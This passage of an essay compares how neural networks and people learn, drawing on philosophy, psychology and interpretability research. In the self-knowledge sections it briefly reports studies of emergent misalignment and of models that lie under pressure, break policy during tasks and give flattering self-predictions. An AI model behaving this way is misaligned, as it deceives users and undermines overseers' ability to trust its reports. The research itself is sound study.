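A similar argument concludes that networks learn because they improve through experience. Rabbi Michael Abraham rejects this conclusion in *Machine Learning*, a 2021 online exchange with his readers. A reader had asked whether a machine that tells cats from dogs shows that people could do so without prior ideas of cats and dogs. Abraham answered that the machine has been through "not learning but training". In his view, it doesn't understand or identify anything, and only acts as a correct identification would require. He compared it to a football that he makes fly north. The ball hasn't decided anything, and its flight doesn't show that a person can walk north without deciding to.

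The ball is a good example of behaviour that fits a description of something intelligent without any intelligence behind it, but it is a poor model of training. Of acquisition, state and exercise, the ball has only exercise, because a kick sends it north once and leaves it no better at going north. Training changes a network's weights, and the network can then sort photographs it was not trained on.

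Abraham's readers challenged him with a case in which nobody gives the machine the right answers. A picture of 10 by 10 dots is a list of 100 numbers, which a program can treat as a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Given a thousand unlabelled pictures, the program tries to divide them into two groups so that pictures in the same group are close together and the groups are far apart. The groups might turn out to be cats and dogs. A person who kicks a ball chooses its direction, but nobody told this program to separate cats from dogs, although somebody did choose how it measures distance.

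Abraham concedes that the reader might have a point if understanding accompanies the brain's calculations without affecting them. In that case, a person might sort animals just as the program does, but also experience understanding. He rejects this view because he thinks it would make deliberation meaningless. His denial that machines learn therefore depends on a disputed theory of the human mind.

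Whether a computer learns also depends on what learning is. In *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, the philosopher of education Zdenko Kodelja (2019) compares several definitions. The best known is by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defines a program as learning from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For the cat detector, T is sorting photographs, P is the share it sorts correctly, and E is the set of labelled examples. By this definition, the network has learned if the examples raise that share.

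Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues set a much stricter standard for learning. They hold that someone has really learned a mathematical function, such as doubling, only if they understand its definition, can give the answer for any number, and can prove that the answers are correct. In a later version, Bringsjord and a colleague treat learning as gaining knowledge, and require a true belief and a justification that the learner can express.

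Networks fail tests that require learners to explain themselves, but so do many people who have obviously learned something. A cyclist can't justify the way she steers, and a four-year-old can't prove that her sentences are grammatical. A definition of learning that requires such explanations excludes the human skills that made the comparison with networks interesting.

The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn set a less strict requirement. He held that human learning must involve gaining knowledge through experience, and that even someone learning by rote has to understand what is going on. On this view, conditioning isn't learning. Kodelja objects that this contradicts the usual view in both psychology and philosophy, and that hardly anyone denies that animals learn. He concludes that machine learning is learning, but so far only at the level of animals and the simpler kinds of human learning.

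Mitchell's definition has the opposite fault of being very easy to satisfy. One version of Arthur Samuel's draughts program simply saved the positions it met and their scores. It got better at openings, so it learned by Mitchell's standard, although it was filling in a table much like the one in Dietrich's second device. Kodelja accepts this consequence, because people also learn by rote. It seems best to accept that networks learn and to treat understanding as a further question. In any case, "training" is a bad word for the alternative to learning. When someone trains a dog to sit, the dog learns to sit, and Ryle used "training" for the kind of teaching that produces intelligent skill. Abraham means something closer to what Ryle called "drill".

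### The purposes that training serves

Dretske's requirement that symbols be relevant to whatever handles them does not depend on how anyone defines learning. Daniel Dennett illustrates the idea behind it in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), though he rejects the conclusion others draw from it. He describes a drinks machine that goes into a certain state whenever someone inserts a US quarter. Sometimes a worthless metal disc has the same effect, and people say the machine has made a mistake.

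Suppose the owner of a vending machine that accepts American quarters moves it to Panama. For some years American mints made the Panamanian quarter-balboa, and standard vending machines could not distinguish it from a quarter. The machine works exactly as before, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, because the machine's users determine which coins it is supposed to detect.

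The same is true of the loss in training. The one-weight network had an input of 2 and a target of 3, and its weight moved towards 1.5. If the trainer changes the target to 4, the weight will move towards 2, and a weight of 1.5, which used to give no error, will give one. If someone swaps the labels on all the pictures of cats and dogs, the network will end up labelling cats as dogs, and training will reduce the loss just as well, because nothing in the procedure makes one set of labels better than the other.

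Dennett thinks that people are not different in kind from computers. On his view, what a person's thoughts are about also depends on the best interpretation, with no deeper fact behind it. Even if he is right, a child has a stake in her mistakes that the network lacks. If she puts salt on her strawberries instead of sugar, she finds out when she tastes them, whatever anyone else intended.

In *Why Computers Can't Act*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argues more generally that machines are not agents. She reasons that an agent must be able to form intentions, that forming intentions requires a first-person perspective (roughly, being able to think of oneself as "I"), and that machines have no such perspective. The argument is valid, but people who think that machines could be agents will reject the last premise. The argument is also about acting rather than learning. Few people would stop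 saying that rats learn their way around mazes if they found out that rats have no concept of themselves.

The tool view is strongest as a claim about purposes. People choose the examples and the loss, and they decide when the result is good enough. This does not prevent a network from learning, since a guide dog learns to stop at kerbs for its owner's purposes. But the dog wanted food before anyone trained it, and the trainer uses that desire when she rewards it, whereas training a network by reward works whether or not the network wants anything. Dretske later developed a theory on which learning can give a system's inner states a function, so even he did not treat every learning system as a mere tool.

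## Whether trained networks can say what they have learned

Unlike a guide dog, a language model can be asked how it reached an answer. If training gives a model something like a person's unconscious skill, the model should perform well but explain its performance badly. People who can't accurately explain what they do usually give an explanation anyway, and psychologists have studied the errors in those explanations.

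### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

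Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone find the solution. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not.

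Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they did something judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than remembering how they decided. For example, the quality of the knit seems a better reason to prefer a pair of stockings than where the pair lay on the table. Polanyi had said that people know more than they can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". The best evidence for their conclusion came from outsiders who only read descriptions of several of the experiments. The outsiders' guesses about what would influence people closely matched the participants' reports, including the mistakes. If the participants had been observing their own minds, they should have known something that the outsiders didn't.

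They admitted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that other influences may have mattered more than the ones they tested. *Telling Just What We Know*, a reply from 2025, makes the more basic objection that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the pairs and that the last pair felt softest, without knowing why it did.

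A more recent experiment is less open to this objection because it measured part of the process itself. *How some skills become second nature* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2026) reports that Alex Armengol-Urpi and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to sort more than 120 images into two groups without telling them the rule. Each image had a coloured, patterned shape on each side, and only one side mattered. Cameras tracked the volunteers' eyes. The two shapes also flickered at different rates, too fast for anyone to notice, and scalp sensors showed which rate a volunteer's brain waves were following.

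At first the volunteers attended to the whole image. As their sorting improved, their attention moved to the side that mattered, but in a survey they said they had looked at the whole image throughout. The researchers then showed them maps of their own attention, and their accuracy on further images rose.

The volunteers were wrong about where they had been looking, which is much simpler than a rule. But a survey may miss brief or uncertain awareness, as Shanks and St. John complained about the questions put to Reber's participants. The volunteers were also improving with practice before they saw the maps. To show how much the maps helped, the researchers would need to compare the volunteers with people who practised for just as long without maps.

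### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares a language model's explanation with what happened inside it. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to something a person can describe, such as a number ending in 9.

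The model worked on the sum in two ways at once. One path used rough sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path used only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

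The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They traced the answer again in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation and found the same features active, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

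The last-digit feature was also active in some surprising places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ended in 9, and 6 plus 9 ends in 5, so the year of volume 36 also ends in 5. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A single mechanism used for both sums and citations is a good candidate for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but the model did not mention it in its explanation.

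Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the model may have learned its explanations by simulating those that people write. This is plausible because, in next-word training, an explanation of a sum scores well if it matches what a person wrote about that sum. The loss does not measure whether the explanation matches what the network did, so training does not directly make its explanations accurate.

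Like the shoppers' answers, the model's reply is plausible but wrong, and it is what an outsider would have guessed. Still, this is one kind of task in one model, and "How did you get that?" is an ambiguous question. People often ask it to learn why an answer is right, and carrying the 1 does show that 36 and 59 make 95.

A bad explanation is only weak evidence that a network's skill is like a person's, since a pocket calculator can't explain itself at all. A network that confidently gives a false explanation resembles people more specifically. But the network learned to explain from human writing, so it may have copied how people explain sums without sharing whatever makes people's explanations go wrong.

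### Tendencies that nobody described

Other experiments seem to contradict the prediction that models will explain themselves badly. Most of them use fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that displayed a tendency, such as making risky decisions, without naming it. They did not train the models to describe themselves. But when they asked one about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

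Plunkett and colleagues made it much harder for a model to describe itself correctly by guessing what AI models are like. They fine-tuned two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices according to randomly generated weights. A model might learn, for instance, to give three times as much weight to the size of a flat as to its rent. General knowledge about AI models would not reveal these weights, but the models could report them fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Training the models to report weights made their reports more accurate.

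Self-descriptions can also change as behaviour changes. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in GPT-4.1 models and then reversed it with further fine-tuning. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful while misaligned than before or afterwards.

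Betley's result does not show that the models use privileged access to their own internals, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* says the result requires it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model could produce this kind of self-description. Adding a single fixed list of numbers to the model's activations had the full effect.

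A simpler explanation is that one change pushes everything the model writes in the same direction. If fine-tuning makes risky choices more likely, it may also make the sentence "I like taking risks" more likely, without the model examining anything. Similarly, a man who has become irritable may say he is fed up with everyone. His remark is good evidence of his irritability, but he is expressing it rather than reporting something he noticed about himself.

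This explanation works less well for Plunkett's random weights, because a general leaning towards risk or harm would not be enough for a model to report the right numbers. But fine-tuning might have stored the weights as facts about the model, which it could recall as it recalls the capital of France. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that their models may have relied on stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring their decisions as they made them.

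### Training a model to explain itself

If models explain themselves badly because training never compares their explanations with their workings, training that does make this comparison might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026; first released November 2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights.

Their main experiment used features like those in the addition study. A feature that is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, might be described as "city names". The researchers took features that already had descriptions, put each feature's pattern directly into a model's input, and trained the model to produce the description. They then tested it on 1,550 features not used in training. Another language model judged how closely each answer matched the existing description.

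To find out whether Llama-3.1-8B had an advantage in explaining itself, they also trained other models to explain it:

| Source of the descriptions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version that follows instructions | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 |
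| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without training to explain | 40.1 |

Training nearly doubled the model's score, and the trained model explained itself better than the unrelated model or the much larger one did. The gap was wider on whole patterns of activity, which the researchers scored differently. There, the trained model scored 49.7 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1.

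But two close relatives explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as it explained itself, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model. The larger model's result supports this, because it scored only 63.9 until the researchers gave it extra help translating the smaller model's patterns into its own.

Training a model to explain itself changes its weights, so Li and colleagues' model was, strictly speaking, explaining an earlier version of itself. If its behaviour changed during training, its explanations might have been out of date by the end. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in *Introspective Coupling*.

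In one of the researchers' tasks, a model answered multiple-choice questions that sometimes included a hint such as "Hint: A". Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The researchers trained it to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. A second part of the loss kept its answers close to the original ones, but some still changed. If the trained model now answered B with or without the hint, the explanation it had learned would be false, because removing the hint would no longer change its answer.

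When the old and new explanations differed in this way, the model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct in stories from the internet, and 63% in a task about refusing requests. The researchers had never shown the model a description of its new behaviour. When they removed the part of the loss that held the model's answers steady, its behaviour moved much further from the explanations it was learning, and the effect disappeared.

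To look for a mechanism, the researchers then copied activations from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another. Changes that altered its answer also tended to alter its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 for the model whose answers they had not held steady. This suggests that the trained model produces its explanation partly through the same computation that produces its answer, much as someone asked what she would order at a restaurant might imagine reading the menu.

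These results weaken the idea that a model can never describe its own skills, but they are still some way from showing that a model can describe how it adds. Guo and colleagues' model learned to report whether a particular part of its input mattered, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that it has metacognitive awareness (awareness of its own thinking).

### Access or inference

A true self-description might come from access to one's own workings or from inference that anyone could make. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the difference with hunger. A person knows she is hungry without watching herself, while others have to infer it from her face or what she says. Philosophers call the person's own way of knowing privileged access.

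Some apparent self-knowledge in models fails this test. For example, a model can write a sentence and then identify whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. A different model given the same prompt and sentence can do this equally well, so the answer need not come from introspection.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much larger test. They measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected, or lie under pressure. They then asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations, and compared the predictions with several alternatives. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track it at all.

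| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
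| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models seem to have used a theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking them about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering, with the models predicting less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI in general. The newer and larger models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

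Blandfort and Pawar checked whether models behave differently from one another, since otherwise each would have little to know about itself in particular. The models differed a great deal on two tests of whether they broke a policy while carrying out a task. On both tests, models that had seen the questions predicted themselves somewhat better than they predicted AI in general. But other models' predictions about themselves were about as good a guide to a model's behavior, so this is slight evidence of self-knowledge.

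In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result without training the models to predict themselves. One task was to predict a particular word of a reply, such as the fifth, without writing the reply first. Another was to predict which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning at length. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them.

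The two studies may disagree because they asked models for different kinds of prediction. A model can predict the fifth word of one reply by using much of the processing that would produce that reply. Predicting how often it would give in across a set of questions would require combining many such predictions, and it is easier to reach a number from a general theory. If so, models have some access to what they are about to do but know very little about how they generally behave.

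Even that access may not amount to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense also requires a model to represent its own states as states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number got too high. Its reports might be very accurate, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense.

Singh and colleagues applied the point to an experiment in which Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt's wording pushed a model towards the concept but nobody altered its activations directly. Four openly available models often reported tampering in this condition too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. These models may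 have been detecting that something was unusual without detecting what it was. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, which might have done better.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a less demanding standard, under which a self-report counts as introspection if it shares computation with the decision it describes. By this standard, there is a good case that Guo and colleagues' model introspects. Singh and colleagues could reply that shared computation shows only where the report came from. The less demanding standard seems more useful for the comparison with human skill, because a cyclist who could reliably say how she steers would have overcome Polanyi's limit, whether or not she represented her own states as states.

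### Putting experts' skill into words

Inferring how people think from what they do can sometimes be a reasonable substitute for direct access to their thinking. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studied how expert maths tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four experts and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to describe how the experts think.

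They then gave different guides to people with no experience of tutoring maths, who wrote their own replies to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide based on interviews, they scored 0.43 below. With the guide based on conversations, they scored 0.09 above, a difference that was not statistically significant.

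This example of Polanyi's paradox, in which an observer states what the experts could not, is less striking than it first appears. Most of the improvement over the interview guide was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the interview guide included encouragement only in a list of options. The experts had therefore mentioned encouragement, though without much emphasis.

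It is also unclear whose knowledge the guide contained. When GPT-4o wrote replies using its own guide, they scored higher than the experts' replies. If the guide only described what experts do, it should have made the replies more like the experts', not better. It may partly describe what GPT-4o, as the judge, scores highly. Cho and colleagues got similar results with other models as judges and checked a sample of scores against experienced tutors' ratings, but people and models can all give high scores to a warm reply that teaches nothing extra.

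The study shows that a model can turn examples of a skill into instructions that help beginners. The model does this by reading what the experts wrote, and it might be no better at describing its own abilities than the experts were at describing theirs.

### The same test for people

Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with AI in general resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. In both cases, the self-reports were no better than predictions made without special access to the person or model. The self-reports seem to have relied on a theory of how people or AI assistants generally behave. If this proves that models lack self-knowledge, a similar conclusion follows for the shoppers.

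That conclusion would cover only part of what people know about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only be repeating a general theory of why people enjoy parties, but he can also check that none of his six worst enemies came, which an outsider might be unable to do. Plunkett's models also had private information, since only someone who knew how the researchers had trained them could have known the weights.

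Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that people might do better if someone coached them in introspection and interrupted them in the middle of a decision. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes a more optimistic view from Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports, combined with other evidence, should again count as "a rich source of data" about thinking.

A model's false account of how it adds is therefore no reason to think its skill is unlike a person's. It also doesn't show that the skill can never be put into words, because both people and models can learn to report more than they do at first. But they may need very different amounts of help. The MIT volunteers apparently used maps of their own attention as soon as they saw them, while Li and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of example explanations.

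## Whether people and networks learn in the same order and make the same mistakes

Psychologists used the errors Reber's participants made to work out what they had learned, and researchers can study a network in the same way. If networks and people learn the parts of a task in the same order and make mistakes on the same items, they may be learning in a similar way, even if neither can explain it.

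### Rules before exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern, each of which came in two versions. A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Each person sorted bugs for 240 trials, with feedback after every answer, and then took a short test without feedback.

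The researchers varied the order of the trials. One group began with only the bugs that fitted the rule, and the share of exceptions then rose in steps to half. A second group saw the same blocks in reverse order. For the third group, exceptions made up a quarter of the trials throughout. Over the whole session, every group saw each bug equally often.

The researchers then trained 207 small networks, one on each person's exact sequence. Each network had three inputs, a middle layer of 32 units and one output, and gradient descent changed its weights after every trial. From the answers at test, the researchers worked out what strategy each person or network was using:

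| Order of training | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

Both people and networks tended to adopt the simple rule first. By the third block of the constant mix, 47.6% of people were using the rule alone and 25.4% had also mastered the exceptions. In the first block, people sorted 44% of the exceptions correctly, which is worse than guessing, because many people were applying the rule to them. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44% before it recovered.

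In a network, this follows from how gradient descent works. Suppose the rule is about wings. In three quarters of the trials, the correction pushes the network towards relying on the wings, and in the other quarter it pushes the opposite way, so overall the network learns to rely on them. Neither the antennae nor the body pattern helps on its own, because half the bugs with each kind of antennae or pattern are good, so the corrections cancel out. Only a combination of features identifies an exception, and a network that starts with tiny weights hardly responds to combinations.

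Once the network has learned the rule, it also has trouble learning exceptions to it. Corrections to early weights depend on the later weights, so if the later weights that would use the antennae are close to zero, the corrections that could make the network use the antennae again are tiny. Rubruck and colleagues think that a gradual rise in exceptions helps the network recover the features it has come to ignore. Similarly, in earlier experiments, people who had learned that colour was irrelevant could go through hundreds of trials without noticing that it now predicted the right answer.

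The match between the networks' scores and people's is partly a result of fitting. The researchers added random noise to the middle layer and made the networks answer at random on 30% of trials. With this lapse rate, even a network that had learned everything would score only 85%. The researchers chose the values of the noise, lapse rate and step size that best reproduced the average human learning curves. But the benefit of starting with simple examples appeared with 34 of the 35 combinations of noise and step size that they tried.

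The share of networks using each strategy differed by about 9 percentage points, on average, from the share of people trained in the same order. When the researchers randomly reassigned the networks to different orders, the difference rose only to 12 points. The networks reflected the effect of order, but much of their resemblance to people did not depend on matching the order of training.

The networks also differed from people in some ways. Starting with simple examples helped people with both kinds of bug, but it made the networks slightly worse on the bugs that fitted the rule and helped them less than people on the exceptions. To find out why, the researchers gave every network an extra block with the usual mix of bugs. After that block, the networks no longer did worse on the rule, and the complex-to-simple order no longer hurt them on the exceptions, so both effects had come from what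 the networks saw last. The simple-to-complex order still helped, but less. The researchers did not give people the extra block, so some people in the complex-to-simple group may have learned the exceptions and then done worse on them because the final block contained none.

If the simple-to-complex order helps learners recover features they have come to ignore, it should help more when they have more to recover. A second experiment tested this prediction with 1,027 people. Before sorting the main set of bugs, half the participants practised on other bugs that they could sort by one feature, and the rest practised on bugs that required combining two. The simple-to-complex order raised the share of people who mastered the rule and its exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature practice, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. The networks showed the same pattern with the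 noise and step size from the first experiment and only their lapse rates refitted.

The effect of earlier practice is better evidence of a shared way of learning than the order of acquisition is, because it is more specific. Almost any learner that picks up the most useful pattern first will learn a rule before its exceptions, and psychologists had already reproduced that order with models that had the rule and its exceptions built in. In the networks, the effect of earlier practice disappeared when the researchers froze the weights leading into the middle layer, so it depended on changes in how the network represented the bugs. Nobody measured the corresponding changes in people's brains, although reaction times suggested that people who had learned to ignore more features benefited more from the simple-to-complex order.

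An older dispute was also about rules and exceptions. Children who already say "went" often go through a period of saying "goed". In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that learned English past tenses without being given a rule and made similar mistakes. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the mistakes came from the training schedule, which began with a few mostly irregular verbs and then suddenly added hundreds of mostly regular ones. They also pointed out that the network made errors no child would make, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". Rubruck and colleagues avoided the problem with the training schedule by giving each network the same sequence as a person.

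### Invented languages

Language models can also learn new word endings in context. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, three artificial-language tasks that psychologists had designed for people. One task introduced nine invented nouns. Some took the regular plural ending -ka, and each of the others had its own ending. Learners then had to form the plurals of new nouns.

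| How often -ka appeared | 5 regular nouns, 4 irregular | 3 regular nouns, 6 irregular |
|---|---|---|
| In the plurals learners saw | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| In adults' answers | 65% | 51.7% |
| In children's answers | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| In o3-mini's answers | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| In GPT-4o's answers | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults used -ka slightly less often than they had encountered it, and o3-mini used it about as often. Children behaved more as if they were deciding whether there was a rule, nearly always using -ka when most nouns were regular and seldom using it otherwise. GPT-4o matched neither group closely, though its use of -ka also dropped sharply when fewer than half the nouns were regular.

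Another task used sentences made of two phrases, each with a short marker word followed by a content word. People quickly learned the word order but struggled to learn which markers went with which content words. The models, by contrast, never accepted an ungrammatical sentence, but GPT-4o rejected about 40% of the grammatical ones and o3-mini rejected nearly all of them. When Ma and Xu asked o3-mini how it had judged the sentences, many of its replies described comparing them with the examples rather than using a general rule.

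The remaining task used strings of letters, much like Reber's, but with feedback after each judgment. Here both models resembled people in that they improved with practice and did better on the simpler of two grammars.

These were small tests, with 5 to 15 runs of a model in each condition, and both models are now old. They also measured learning from the input, so they provide little evidence about how training changes weights. Still, o3-mini resembled adults on the plurals and GPT-4o did not, so it is hard to say that networks in general learn a language as people do.

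### The Dreyfuses' prediction

Dreyfus and Dreyfus predicted in 1992 that neural networks would generalise differently from people and from one another. They argued that a network has so many weights that many different settings can fit even tens of thousands of examples. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the two inputs are always equal in training and the target is that same number, weights of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do weights of 0 and 1. But if the inputs are later 3 and 5, the first pair of weights gives 3 and the second gives 5.

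Human experts learn from different cases in different orders and still tend to agree. Dreyfus and Dreyfus attributed this to early instruction, which gives beginners a shared starting point. They thought a network would generalise in ways people find reasonable only if it had the brain's size, structure and initial connections, and a human upbringing.

They illustrated the danger with a story, which they called a legend, about an army network that was meant to spot tanks among trees but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. According to the archived post *Detecting Tanks*, Hubert Dreyfus told the story in almost the same words in a book that year, but did not call it a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions and concludes that it probably never happened. The story likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about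 an early network at a conference in the 1960s.

Networks sometimes make this kind of mistake. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky recalled a friend's machine that could tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. When Minsky looked through the scores, he noticed that the two sets had different notes in one corner of the page, and his friend confirmed that the machine had been using them.

It is easier now than in 1992 to test whether separately trained networks differ from one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations (the lists of numbers they produce inside themselves for a given input) grow more alike, even if one network was trained on pictures and another on text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified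 two flaws in the evidence. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to networks with longer lists of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match closely by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recorded the similarity scores that chance alone produced, and counted only similarity above that level. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to the vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45.

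A measure based on neighbours held up much better. For each item, the researchers found the ten others whose representations were closest to it in each network, and counted how many the two networks had in common. The correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More capable networks therefore agree more on which things are most alike, though not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern using a different measure of distance. Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that networks would reach this sort of agreement, because they worried about what a network would count as the same type of thing.

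Not all of the similarity comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and found that they were more alike before training (a similarity score of 0.864) than after it (0.612). The scores come from one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, so the exact figures may not mean much. Even so, networks with the same design may look alike for that reason alone.

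Networks that represent things similarly could still give different answers, so we should compare their mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answers, especially if they shared a developer or a design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they shared neither. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found between 0.1 and 0.3. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions, and a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

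Dreyfus and Dreyfus were therefore mostly wrong that networks differ from one another, at least for today's large language models. Part of the reason, and one they would have accepted, may be that these models learn from much of the same text. This could give them a shared starting point, much as early instruction does for human experts.

Their prediction that networks would generalise unlike people has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. But their average fell to 85.8% when each had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

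About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving pictures, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. A model can be better than nearly everyone at mathematics and still miscount mugs, which would be a strange combination in a person. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

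### Habit first, reasoning later

Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that networks would generalise more like people if they learned in the same order as human experts, starting with concepts and rules and then gaining experience of particular cases. They added that nobody knew how to build a network that could start that way.

Developers have since trained language models in roughly the opposite order. A model first learns to predict text, which lets it respond fluently without a separate stage of instruction in rules. Developers then use rewards to train it to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the model's input, so each step can build on the earlier ones.

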